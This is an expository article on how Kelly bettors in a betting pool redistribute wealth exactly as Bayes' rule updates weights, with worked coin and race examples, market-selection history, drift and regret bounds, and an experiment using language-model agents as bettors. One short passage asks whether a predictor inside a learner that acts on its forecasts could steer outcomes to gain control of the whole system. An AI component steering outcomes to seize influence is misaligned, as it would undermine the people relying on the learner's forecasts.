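# Bayesian updating as wealth dynamics among competing predictors

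## Predictors, weights and bets

Bayesian updating is a rule for shifting trust among competing hypotheses as evidence comes in. A betting market moves money among people who disagree about what will happen. If the bettors stake their money in a particular way, each bettor's share of the money changes exactly as a Bayesian's trust in the matching hypothesis would. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have all used this equivalence. It lets one think concretely about any learning system that combines many sources of prediction, by asking which sources would get rich.

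### Averaging two forecasts

Here, a predictor is anything that assigns probabilities to the next outcome. In Bayesian statistics it is usually a hypothesis, and in a market it is a bettor or trader.

Take a coin of unknown bias and two predictors. Predictor A gives heads a probability of 0.6 on every toss, and predictor B gives it 0.3. Someone who does not know which to rely on can average them. With half the weight on each, the average gives heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Statisticians call such an average a mixture. The weight on a predictor is the probability, in the eyes of the person doing the averaging, that this predictor is the right one. It is a prior weight before the toss and a posterior weight after it, and Bayes' rule connects them:

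posterior weight = prior weight × (probability the predictor gave to the outcome) ÷ (probability the mixture gave to the outcome)

If the coin lands heads, A's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.45, or two thirds, and B's falls to one third. The mixture now gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, although A still gives 0.6 and B still gives 0.3. If the next toss lands tails, A's weight drops to about 0.53, because A gave tails a probability of 0.4 and B gave it 0.7.

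A predictor gains weight whenever it gave the outcome a higher probability than the mixture did, even if that probability was low. A predictor that gave the outcome a probability of zero loses all its weight and can never regain it, because each update multiplies the predictor's current weight, which is now zero.

### Log loss and relative entropy

Predictors can be compared over many rounds by their log loss, where lower is better. A predictor's loss in each round is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and these losses are summed over rounds. On the first toss, A's loss is −ln 0.6, about 0.51, and B's is −ln 0.3, about 1.20. After both tosses, A's total is 1.43, B's is 1.56, and the mixture's is 1.49.

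This score suits Bayes' rule because the rule multiplies probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums. If A and B start with equal weights, the ratio of A's weight to B's is always *e* raised to the gap between their total losses. Here the gap is 0.134, which gives a ratio of 1.14, or weights of 0.533 and 0.467.

Log loss over a few tosses is partly luck. Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, takes the luck out: it is the extra log loss per round that one should expect from using a given belief instead of the true probabilities. For a belief *q* and true probabilities *p*, it is the sum over outcomes of *p* ln(*p*/*q*). If the coin really lands heads 60 per cent of the time, someone who believes it fair pays

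0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

per toss. Predictor B, at 0.3, pays about 0.192, and A pays nothing. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, whose work recurs throughout this subject, use relative entropy to measure how wrong a trader is. As Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, point out, it is never negative and is zero only when the belief is exactly right, but it is not a true distance. Believing 0.3 when the truth is 0.6 costs 0.192, while believing 0.6 when the truth is 0.3 costs 0.184.

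### Betting pools and prices

Many racecourses run a parimutuel pool, in which all stakes go into one pot and the people who backed the winner divide it in proportion to their stakes. Suppose bettors stake 500 units on the first horse, 300 on the second and 200 on the third. If the third horse wins, its backers divide the 1,000 units and receive five for each unit staked. The price of a claim to one unit if that horse wins is therefore 0.2. The three horses' prices, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, add up to one, and one can read them as the crowd's probabilities.

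That reading has some support. The Bell Labs researcher John Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, noted that pools tend towards fair odds. If the third horse wins more often than one race in five, bettors can profit by repeatedly backing it, and their extra money lowers the payout. Real tracks also keep a percentage, so the odds are slightly off. The reading needs more care in a whole economy, where total wealth may be larger in some circumstances than in others, because a price then also reflects people's attitudes to risk. To define a correct price, Blume and Easley remove this complication by assuming that total wealth stays fixed and only its division is uncertain.

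In economics, an Arrow security is a claim that pays one unit in one state of the world and nothing in any other. A bet on one horse, scaled to pay one unit, is an example. A market is complete if people can bet on every outcome separately. If the track took bets only on the first horse against the rest of the field, the market would be incomplete, because someone who thought the crowd had misjudged the second horse against the third could not bet on that opinion.

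In a complete market without a track percentage, buying one claim on each outcome costs one unit and returns one unit for certain. Spreading money over all the outcomes in proportion to their prices therefore has the same effect as not betting it. We can thus assume without loss of generality that every bettor stakes everything in every round, which simplifies the mathematics considerably.

### The Kelly rule

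Kelly considered how much of their money a gambler should bet when a private wire carries the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams before the bookmakers have them. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should bet everything each time, doubling the money with every bet. If it is sometimes wrong, betting everything still maximises the *expected* fortune, but the first false tip wipes the gambler out, and a false tip is certain to come over an unlimited run of bets.

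Kelly therefore looked at the growth rate. Let the coin land heads with probability 0.6, let the odds be even, and let the gambler stake a fraction *f* of current wealth on heads every time. Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and each loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The logarithm of wealth is then a sum of independent terms, so by the law of large numbers its average growth per toss settles down to

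0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

This is also the expected logarithm of the factor by which one toss multiplies wealth, so maximising expected log wealth in each round maximises long-run growth. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), so *f* = 0.2. The gambler should stake 20 per cent of current wealth, which then grows at about 0.020 per toss. The table shows what happens to 25 dollars over 300 tosses at different stakes. "Typical" wealth is the median, which results from 180 heads and 120 tails.

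| Stake on heads | Log growth per toss | Typical final wealth (dollars) | Mean final wealth (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0150 | about 2,300 | about 9,500 |
| 20% | 0.0201 | about 10,500 | about 3.2 million |
| 40% | −0.0024 | about 12 | about 270 billion |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0 | about 14 trillion trillion |

The mean keeps rising with the stake because a few very lucky runs dominate it. Almost everyone who stakes 40 per cent for long enough loses nearly all their money.

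Kelly's more general result is that, with several outcomes and no track percentage, a bettor who wants the fastest growth divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to how likely they think each one is, ignoring the posted odds. A bettor who follows this rule is called a Kelly bettor. For the coin, this means betting 60 per cent on heads and 40 per cent on tails. At even odds, the 40 per cent on tails cancels 40 of the 60 per cent on heads, leaving the net stake of 20 per cent.

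The growth rate of 0.020 equals the relative entropy worked out above for a person who believes the coin is fair, because even odds amount to a price of 0.5, which matches that person's belief. A Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied each round by belief divided by price. If the belief is correct, the expected log growth is therefore the relative entropy between the truth and the price, which measures the market's error.

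Kelly attributed the logarithm to repeated betting with reinvested winnings, not to how much the gambler enjoys money. He noted that a gambler who could bet only one dollar a week, without reinvesting winnings, would do best to put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. Kelly compared his rule only with other fixed ways of dividing the money. In 1961 the statistician Breiman gave it a stronger justification by showing that maximising expected log wealth is optimal in the long run, both for reaching a target fortune in few trials and for having a large fortune after a fixed number of trials. These results don't justify the rule for someone who only wants the highest mean wealth. The essay *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* disputes the common defence that the rule also maximises mean wealth over enough bets, and the last column of the table supports this objection.

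People don't follow the rule by instinct either. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young professionals, 25 dollars each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin that they knew to be 60 per cent heads. Winnings were capped at 250 dollars. Players who steadily bet 10 to 20 per cent of their money on heads would have reached the cap about 95 per cent of the time, but only 21 per cent of the players reached it, and 28 per cent went bust. Eighteen of the 61 bet everything on a single toss, and two thirds bet on tails at least once. The match between betting and Bayes' rule therefore holds for idealised bettors, and a crowd at a racecourse is unlikely to reproduce it exactly.

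### Where the idea came from

Two lines of work, largely separate for decades, lead to the identity. One is Kelly's, in information theory. The other began in economics as an argument about whether it matters that real firms do not calculate the way textbook firms do. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces that argument to Armen Alchian, who wrote in 1950 that the economy selects whoever makes profits, whether by reasoning or by luck. Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953. He argued that firms that happen to behave like profit maximisers prosper while the others lose resources, so economists may treat firms as maximisers. Alchian had been more cautious, noting that selection works on the competitors who are present, and the fastest wins "even if all the competitors loaf". The same limit applies to a mixture of predictors, where Bayes' rule can only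 shift weight among the hypotheses the mixture contains.

In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the argument to forecasts. He reasoned that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, their forecasts would have more influence on prices, and prices would move towards true values. This is very nearly Bayesian updating, but nobody had proved it. Blume and Easley began thinking about the problem in 1981 and named it the market selection hypothesis. In 1992 they published a formal analysis in which the investment rule with the highest expected growth in its share of wealth wins, and a perfectly rational trader can lose to an irrational one. In their 2008 survey they concluded that "the market is a Bayesian learner" after finding that, in an economy of equally patient traders with logarithmic utility, wealth shares evolve by the formula for revising Bayesian weights.

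Computer scientists reached the same result by asking how a market's forecast compares with that of its *best* trader rather than its average one. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved that in a market of Kelly bettors the price is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs and that each round redistributes wealth by Bayes' rule. They credit the pricing result to earlier work by the economist Mark Rubinstein. Their traders take the price as given and, in the basic model, infer nothing from it about what others know, which is a strong assumption about people but a natural one if the traders represent hypotheses.

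Modellers have since used the correspondence to make scores easier to interpret. In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026), a forecasting model's bankroll represents its credibility. Two models that start with equal bankrolls might hold 45 and 55 per cent of the total after some trading. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) explains a common score for models of recorded brain activity in terms of the winnings of a player who bets against a baseline model.

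Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an idealised artificial agent should reason and decide, have taken the idea furthest. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which cites Beygelzimer and colleagues, treats a reasoner's probability for a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. It requires that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits at those prices. The essay *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* starts from a theorem by Andrew Critch about an AI that serves several people with different beliefs and wishes. If the AI's policy cannot be improved for one person without making it worse for another, the AI acts as though each person had a weight, which Bayes' rule updates as observations arrive. A person's weight is their share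 of control over what the AI does, so the people are in effect betting that control on their beliefs.

A predictor with nearly all the weight determines the system's forecast. If the system also acts on its forecasts, that predictor can affect the outcomes on which its future weight depends. This raises the question of how one component can gain control of the whole learner, and whether accurate prediction is the only way.

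## One round of betting is one Bayesian update

Suppose the predictors in a betting pool have one unit of money in total, so that each predictor's wealth is also its share of the total. Predictor *i* has wealth *w*ᵢ and gives outcome *s* a probability *p*ᵢ(*s*). In each round it bets all its wealth, putting *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(*s*) on each outcome *s*. These stakes add up to *w*ᵢ because its probabilities add up to one.

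The price of an outcome is the fraction of the pot that the predictors have staked on it:

price(*s*) = sum over all predictors of *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(*s*)

If *s* happens, each unit staked on it returns 1 ÷ price(*s*). Predictor *i* therefore finishes the round with

new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(*s*) ÷ price(*s*)

This is Bayes' rule with different names for the terms.

| In the betting pool | In Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
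| Wealth share before the round | Prior weight |
| Fraction of its own wealth the predictor staked on the outcome that happened | Probability the predictor gave to that outcome |
| Price of that outcome | Probability the mixture gave to that outcome |
| Wealth share after the round | Posterior weight |

Dividing by the mixture's probability in Bayes' rule makes the weights add up to one again, just as paying the whole pot to the winners makes the shares in the pool add up to one. The derivation involves no bargaining or theory of how prices form.

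### Three predictors and one coin

Suppose three predictors hold shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and give heads probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Probability given to heads | Share before | Stake on heads | Stake on tails | Share after heads | Share after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.678 | 0.244 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.254 | 0.366 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.068 | 0.390 |
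| Total | 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |

The two stake columns add up to the prices, 0.59 for heads and 0.41 for tails. A predictor's share after heads is its stake on heads divided by 0.59. The predictor at 0.5 considers both sides equally likely, but it loses money on heads and makes money on tails because it gave heads a lower probability than the market did, and tails a higher one.

The price of heads in the next round is 0.683 after heads and 0.456 after tails. The price changes only because money moves between the predictors, whose own probabilities stay the same. Heads followed by tails leaves the shares at 0.428, 0.401 and 0.171, and so does tails followed by heads, because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

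Nobody should expect to gain under the market's probabilities. The top predictor's expected share is 0.59 × 0.678 + 0.41 × 0.244, which is the 0.5 it started with. Likewise, a Bayesian cannot expect the next observation to raise the weight on a particular hypothesis on average. But each predictor expects to gain under its own probabilities. The predictor at 0.8 expects its share to rise to 0.591, the one at 0.5 expects 0.310 and the one at 0.2 expects 0.326. They can't all be right, but they are willing to bet with one another because each expects to gain.

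### Buying and selling at a quoted price

Most betting markets differ from a racecourse pool. People buy claims at a quoted price, back only the side they think is cheap and keep the rest of their money in cash. Beygelzimer and colleagues derived the identity for a market of this kind with two outcomes. Their Kelly bettors take the price as given. A bettor whose probability *p* for heads is above the price spends this fraction of their wealth on heads:

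(*p* − price) ÷ (1 − price)

A bettor whose probability *p* is below the price spends a fraction (price − *p*) ÷ price of their wealth on tails. An auctioneer, who makes no profit or loss, adjusts the price until there are equal numbers of claims on heads and tails.

These stakes are the pool's stakes minus the bets that cancel. In the pool, the predictor at 0.8 puts 80 per cent of its money on heads and 20 per cent on tails. A claim on tails costs 0.41, so the 20 per cent buys 0.488 claims for each unit of the predictor's wealth. An equal number of claims on heads costs 0.288. Together the two sets of claims pay 0.488 however the coin lands, so they are equivalent to holding 0.488 in cash. That leaves 0.8 − 0.288 = 0.512 on heads, which matches the formula.

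The market clears at the price where bettors want as many claims on heads as on tails. A bettor with wealth *w* whose belief *p* is above the price wants *w*(*p* − price) claims on heads, divided by price × (1 − price). A bettor whose belief is below the price wants *w*(price − *p*) claims on tails, divided by the same quantity. Since the divisor is the same for everyone, the two sides match when the wealth-weighted disagreement above the price equals the wealth-weighted disagreement below it. This happens only when the price is the wealth-weighted average of the beliefs. For the three predictors, that average is 0.59, where the side above has 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105 and the side below has 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.105. At a price of 0.5, they would want 0.6 claims on heads and only 0.24 on tails, so the price would have to rise. When all the bettors are equally wealthy, the price is the plain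 average of their beliefs, and *Condorcet Markets* (2023) restates the result in this form.

Only 0.434 of the money is now at risk, whereas all of it was at risk in the pool. If the coin lands heads, the predictor at 0.8 has 0.244 in cash and collects 0.434, for a total of 0.678. The other two are left with 0.254 and 0.068. All three shares are the same as in the pool.

### A hundred bettors who never learn

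Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated such a market over 150 rounds. The 100 Kelly bettors started with equal shares of the money, and each had a fixed belief about the probability of an event, drawn at random between 0 and 1. They traded on that same event in every round, and none of them knew that its true probability was 0.5. The price stayed very close to the fraction of rounds in which the event had happened so far.

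After 15 rounds, the event had happened 10 times. Beygelzimer and colleagues plotted each bettor's wealth against their belief, and the points lay on the curve of a Beta distribution with parameters 11 and 6. A Bayesian who started with every possible frequency equally likely would reach the same distribution after 10 successes and 5 failures.

Each success multiplies a bettor's wealth by *p* ÷ price and each failure by (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − price). Everyone faces the same prices, so after 15 rounds wealth is proportional to *p*¹⁰(1 − *p*)⁵. This is the formula for that Beta curve up to a constant, which explains the fit. The curve peaks at two thirds, where a bettor holds about 3.4 per cent of the money. A bettor at 0.9 has a twentieth as much. The price is close to the curve's average, 11/17, or about 0.65.

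A bettor who believed 0.5, the true probability, would at that point have 43 per cent as much money as one who believed two thirds. The event had happened more often than its true probability would predict, so bettors who overestimated that probability had done better. A Bayesian with the same data would also have overestimated it, and more rounds would correct the error in both cases.

In the simulations, traders who followed the Kelly rule exchanged wealth among themselves according to Bayes' rule, even when other traders bet differently. This follows from the formula. In each round, the ratio of two Kelly bettors' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the outcome, and the price cancels, whoever set it. Other kinds of bettor may therefore move the price away from the average of the Kelly bettors' beliefs without affecting this update.

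### Groups that bet as one

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has pointed out that a group of Kelly bettors acts as a single Kelly bettor with the group's combined money and the wealth-weighted average of its beliefs. In Garrabrant's example, an outsider offers even odds on a coin flip. One bettor has 100 dollars and gives heads a 60 per cent chance, while a friend has 100 dollars and gives heads a 10 per cent chance. The first bettor puts a net 20 dollars on heads and the friend puts a net 80 dollars on tails, so together they have a net 60 dollars on tails.

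Marge has 200 dollars and knows nothing about the coin except what the other two believe. She thinks each is equally likely to be right, so she gives heads 35 per cent. Her Kelly bet is 130 dollars on tails and 70 on heads, or a net 60 dollars on tails, the same as the other two's combined net bet.

The coin lands heads. The first bettor now has 120 dollars, the friend has 20, and Marge has 140. The first bettor gave heads six times the probability that the friend did, so by Bayes' rule Marge now trusts them six to one, and her probability for heads becomes 37/70, or about 53 per cent. At even odds she bets a net 8 dollars on heads. The first bettor bets 24 dollars on heads and the friend bets 16 on tails, which is also a net 8 dollars on heads. Marge's trust in the two is in the same ratio as their money, although she never looked at how much they had.

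The general proof is that a group's total stake on an outcome, the sum of *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(*s*) over its members, equals the group's wealth multiplied by its wealth-weighted average belief. A predictor that updates by Bayes' rule can therefore be counted as one bettor or as a group of bettors who never update, with the same result. This also holds for a mixture whose members are themselves mixtures.

In a related result, *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (2013) describes a group's combined demand for a security as that of one rational "super-agent" whose belief is the equilibrium price. Garrabrant's version also covers a group that bets against outsiders at some other price.

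Pooling fails for bettors who put everything on the side they think more likely. Marge would stake 200 dollars on tails, while the other two would each stake 100 dollars on opposite sides, and their bets would cancel. Pooling also fails if the outsider charges for bets, for example by paying winners a profit of only 95 cents for each dollar staked. The first bettor would then put about 17.90 dollars on heads and the friend about 79.50 on tails, a net 61.60 on tails. A single bettor with their combined 200 dollars and average belief would put only 56.30 on tails, and would avoid paying the charge on bets that cancel.

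### Forecasts that change before the event

In all these examples the coin lands before anyone bets again. Forecasts of an election or a basketball game change many times before the result is known, and averaging their log losses ignores the order in which they were made. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* lets the forecasters trade again after each revision, with their earlier bets still open. In its main example, Bob and Alice begin with 50 dollars each and, at the start of each quarter, estimate the home team's chance of winning.

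| Start of quarter | Bob's forecast | Alice's forecast | Price | Bob's wealth | Alice's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 65% | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | $45.05 | $54.95 |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 66% | $45.05 | $54.95 |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% | $40.55 | $59.45 |

Alice and Bob make the same four forecasts in a different order, so their average log loss is the same. Alice gets richer because she reaches each new estimate first. At the start, Bob spends 21.43 dollars betting on a home win. He would have 61.54 dollars if the home team won and 28.57 dollars if it didn't. When the price falls to 50 per cent, his position is worth the average of the two, 45.05 dollars, which he takes into the next round of betting.

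Those two possible fortunes, divided by the 100 dollars in the market, are the posterior weights that Bayes' rule would give Bob after a win and after a loss. His share of the money during the game is therefore the average of these two weights under the market's current probabilities. Philosophers call this update Jeffrey conditioning, after Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it for uncertain evidence. Once the result is certain, it reduces to Bayes' rule.

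The uncertain evidence here comes from the forecasters themselves. By the fourth quarter Bob and Alice agree, their remaining bets cancel, and Bob finishes with 40.55 dollars whichever team wins. Alice would have made the same profit if the home team had lost, because she was the first to reach an estimate that both came to share. Wealth in such a market partly measures how well a forecaster anticipates what the others will believe. If they all move towards the same wrong estimate, the first to move makes money.

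The paper tests the method on simulated games in which the first side to reach 100 points wins, as long as it leads by two. One model uses the true chance of winning a point, and the other has a flaw. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 games in which each method scored the correct model higher.

| True chance of winning a point | Flaw in the wrong model | By wealth | By average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
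| 50% | Assumes 53% | 55.1% | 49.9% |
| 53% | Assumes 50% | 76.3% | 80.5% |
| 50% | Overreacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% |
| 50% | Drifts at random | 74.4% | 57.6% |

Wealth is best at identifying models whose forecasts change for no good reason, but it does worse than log loss in the second row. Its advantage grows when the models carry their winnings from game to game. After 50 games, wealth was at least as accurate as log loss in 108 of 110 pairings of a right and a wrong model. The two methods agree on separate events if every forecast settles before the next one and the models start with equal money. The richer model is then always the one with the lower total loss. The methods disagree here because averaging treats dozens of forecasts of a single result as if they were dozens of results.

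### What the identity assumes

The identity holds in every round for any sequence of outcomes, even if the outcomes aren't random and nobody's beliefs are correct. This is also why one can bound how much worse the price predicts than the best predictor. The identity depends on four conditions, some of which are true by definition when the predictors are hypotheses in someone's calculation but are assumptions about behaviour when the predictors are people.

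A hypothesis bets in proportion to its probabilities by definition, because whoever sets up the calculation decides how it bets. Saying that a person bets in proportion to their beliefs is a strong assumption about behaviour. Payouts from the pool depend only on the stakes, so any bettor who divides all their money among the outcomes is treated as though the fractions were their probabilities, whatever they actually believe.

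If the three predictors in the coin example cared only about expected money, the one at 0.8 would bet everything on heads and the one at 0.2 would bet everything on tails. The market would clear at 0.5, where the predictor at 0.5 is indifferent and can supply the remaining money on tails. One toss would either leave the predictor at 0.8 with nothing or give it all the money. Bayes' rule has either effect only when a hypothesis assigns an outcome zero probability.

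The identity also fails, though less dramatically, when bettors are more cautious. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that if traders have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that they risk the same sum whether rich or poor, the price is a weighted geometric average of their beliefs. Winning money does not give these traders more influence over the price, so the market cannot learn from past results.

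Massari (2020), in *Price Probabilities*, covers a wider family of traders in a complete market with constant total wealth. They are equally patient and share a degree of risk aversion γ, where γ = 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility and higher values to more caution. Scaled to add up to one, the prices give a sequence of outcomes a probability proportional to

(sum over traders of *c*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ^(1/γ))^γ

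where *p*ᵢ is the probability that trader *i* gave to the sequence and *c*ᵢ is the trader's initial share of consumption. With γ = 1 this is the Bayesian mixture. Other values can produce probabilities that don't fit together. Give the three predictors γ = 2 and initial shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Prices for a single toss then imply a probability of 0.597 for heads, while prices for pairs of tosses imply 0.602 for heads on the first. Massari proved that probabilities formed in this way are consistent over time only if all the traders have logarithmic utility.

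For a round of betting to match a Bayesian update, the market must accept bets on every outcome. Suppose again that a track accepts bets only on the first of three horses against the field, and that two equally rich predictors both give that horse a probability of 0.5. One gives the second horse 0.4 and the other gives it 0.1. If the second horse wins, Bayes' rule moves their weights to 0.8 and 0.2, but no money moves between them because their bets were identical.

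**No money enters or leaves the pool.** This condition is a matter of accounting, and it is stricter than necessary. If the track keeps 10 per cent of every payout, all the predictors lose the same proportion and their shares still follow Bayes' rule. But Kelly showed that a bettor who wants fast growth should then hold back some cash instead of betting everything, because bets that cancel each other out now lose money.

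The economy in Blume and Easley's leading example works the same way. Its traders consume part of their wealth each period and invest the rest. With logarithmic utility and equal patience, they all invest the same fraction, which cancels when comparing any two traders' wealth. Equal saving rates are an assumption about people's behaviour, and the identity fails if the rates differ.

**Taking the price as given.** The pool doesn't need this assumption because its predictors stake by a fixed rule. In the market with quoted prices, bettors must ignore both the effect of their own bets on the price and what they could infer from the price about other people's information. However, a bettor who partly trusts the market can bet a fraction of the Kelly stake.

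A bettor can reasonably ignore its own effect on the price only if its share of the money is small. The predictor at 0.8 owns half the money in the coin example. If the other two keep their stakes fixed in the pool, it can raise its expected log wealth by putting about 68 per cent of its money on heads instead of 80. The price of heads then falls from 0.59 to 0.53, further from the richest predictor's belief. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* studies a closed contest of this kind among forecasters. It finds that the scoring is not proper, meaning that a forecaster can sometimes do better by misreporting their belief. Under realistic conditions, though, near honesty is an equilibrium, so no forecaster gains by departing from it if the others are nearly honest. The incentive to shade a bet grows with the bettor's share of the money, so it is strongest for the predictor with the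 most influence on the price.

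## How fast wealth moves to the better predictor

The price cancels from the ratio of two predictors' wealth, so each round multiplies that ratio only by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the outcome. After any number of rounds, therefore, predictors *i* and *j* have

ln(*w*ᵢ ÷ *w*ⱼ) = starting log ratio + *j*'s total log loss − *i*'s total log loss

Other predictors don't appear in this formula, however rich they are.

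Suppose the outcomes are independent draws from fixed true probabilities. By the law of large numbers, the average change in the log ratio per round then settles down to a constant, which mathematicians call the drift:

drift = relative entropy of *j*'s belief − relative entropy of *i*'s belief

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) uses this formula as the starting point for comparing investors. The formula holds even if neither predictor is right. For the 0.6 coin, the drift from a predictor at 0.3 towards one at 0.5 is 0.192 − 0.020 = 0.172, so the second predictor's wealth relative to the first's grows by about 19 per cent per toss in the long run.

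No bettor can gain on the predictor at 0.5 by more than 0.020 in log wealth per toss on average, because staking the true probabilities already maximises expected log growth. In *The optimal betting wealth growth rate*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) derive the corresponding maximum rate for a bettor who has to make money against every hypothesis in a set at once. That rate is at most the smallest relative entropy between the truth and a member of the set, and it can be lower. In one of their examples, that relative entropy is positive but no betting strategy makes wealth grow.

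In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) ran a small test of the drift formula with language models as the bettors. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 received partial information about three fair coin flips and gave probabilities for the eight possible results. The difference between two agents' growth rates in a betting pool matched the difference in the information implied by their reported probabilities to within 0.046 log units per round. But Qian computed both quantities from the same reports, and they are equal by definition if the reports are perfectly calibrated, so the test is mostly a check on calibration.

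Qian also ran a live market, in which three agents chose their own bets for 40 rounds. All three observed the same coin flip, one perfectly and the others through sensors that were wrong 10 and 25 per cent of the time. With ideal betting, the best-informed agent gains 0.325 log units per round on the second best, or a factor of about 440,000 over 40 rounds. In all five runs, the best-informed agent ended with at least 99.9 per cent of the money. Two agents with identical information should have stayed level, but they didn't in two of the four runs that Qian could score. The agents were betting everything on one result, so when the two happened to choose differently, the one that guessed wrong could never recover.

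### A thousand-to-one start

Take the 0.6 coin again. One predictor knows the true probability but starts with a thousandth of the money. Its only rival gives heads 0.5 and has the rest. The log of their wealth ratio starts at −ln 999, or −6.91, and the drift is 0.0201 per toss. The correct predictor catches up after an average of about

6.91 ÷ 0.0201 ≈ 343 tosses.

The actual path is erratic because the standard deviation of a single toss is 0.199, ten times the drift. Heads raises the log ratio by 0.182 and tails lowers it by 0.223. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of tosses and reaches 3.7 after 343. If the log ratio is then one standard deviation below its mean, the correct predictor has 2.5 per cent of the money, and if it is one standard deviation above, 97.5 per cent.

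| Tosses | Correct predictor's share, average number of heads | Share, heads one standard deviation below average | Share, heads one standard deviation above average | Chance that it holds more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 5.3% | 0.3% | 48% | 14% |
| 343 | 50% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 51% |
| 500 | 96% | 22% | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

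The correct predictor holds only a small share of the wealth for a long time, then gains most of it fairly quickly. In an average run, its share rises from 5 to 96 per cent between toss 200 and toss 500. Its growth rate relative to its competitors doesn't change during this time, but a constant rate changes a share near a half much more than a share near zero.

Halving the rival's error, so that it gives heads 0.55 instead of 0.5, would reduce the drift to 0.0051 and make the wait four times as long, about 1,356 tosses. For two similar beliefs, the variance per toss is roughly twice the drift, so the standard deviation at parity would still be 3.7 and the result there would depend no less on luck.

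Statisticians use the same calculation to plan experiments. In testing by betting, a researcher bets against a hypothesis and treats the winnings as evidence against it. *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* (Orabona, 2026) gives the expected time for a bettor with a suitable strategy to multiply the stake by a large factor as approximately the logarithm of that factor divided by the growth rate. Here the factor is 999.

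### How far luck can carry a wrong predictor

Each head multiplies the ratio of the rival's wealth to the correct predictor's by 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.833, and each tail multiplies it by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Since 0.6 × 0.833 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 1, the ratio's expected value stays the same, but its logarithm falls on average with each toss. A few lucky runs keep the average ratio up, as they did for the gambler who staked too much.

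The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a quantity of this kind has a chance of at most 1/*k* of ever reaching *k* times its starting value, however long the betting continues. As *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) recounts, Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin: a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning the casino's entire capital.

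For the thousand-to-one start, Ville's inequality means that the correct predictor's share has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever falling below about 1 in 20,000. The true chance is at least 4 per cent. The multiple eventually goes to zero on runs where it never rises twentyfold, so the runs where it does rise twentyfold must account for all of its expected value. One toss can carry it past the twentyfold mark by a factor of at most 1.25, to 25 times its starting value, so the chance of getting there is at least 1 in 25.

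The same inequality gives a significance test that does not require a fixed number of observations. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* applies it to a model that bets against a baseline. If the baseline is true, the model has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying its money by 20. A researcher can therefore watch the bankroll continuously and reject the baseline at the 5 per cent level as soon as the bankroll reaches 20 times its starting value.

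### The most that a mixture can lose

The drift calculation assumes fixed true probabilities. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a different result that holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one that an adversary chooses after seeing all the forecasts. Their proof uses the fact that no predictor can own more than all the money.

Multiplying together predictor *i*'s one-round updates gives

final *w*ᵢ = starting *w*ᵢ × *e*^(mixture's total log loss − *i*'s total log loss)

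The final share is at most one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

mixture's total log loss ≤ *i*'s total log loss + ln(1/starting *w*ᵢ)

This holds for every predictor, including whichever one turns out to be best. In the example, the mixture's total loss never exceeds the correct predictor's by more than ln 1,000, or 6.91, even after a million tosses.

The proof also gives the exact gap between the mixture's loss and a predictor's loss, which is the logarithm of the factor by which the predictor's share has grown. At parity the correct predictor's share has risen from 0.001 to 0.5, so the mixture has lost ln 500, or 6.21, more than that predictor. This is nine tenths of the maximum gap, and all the remaining tosses together can add only 0.69. If a predictor's share has shrunk, the mixture has done better than that predictor.

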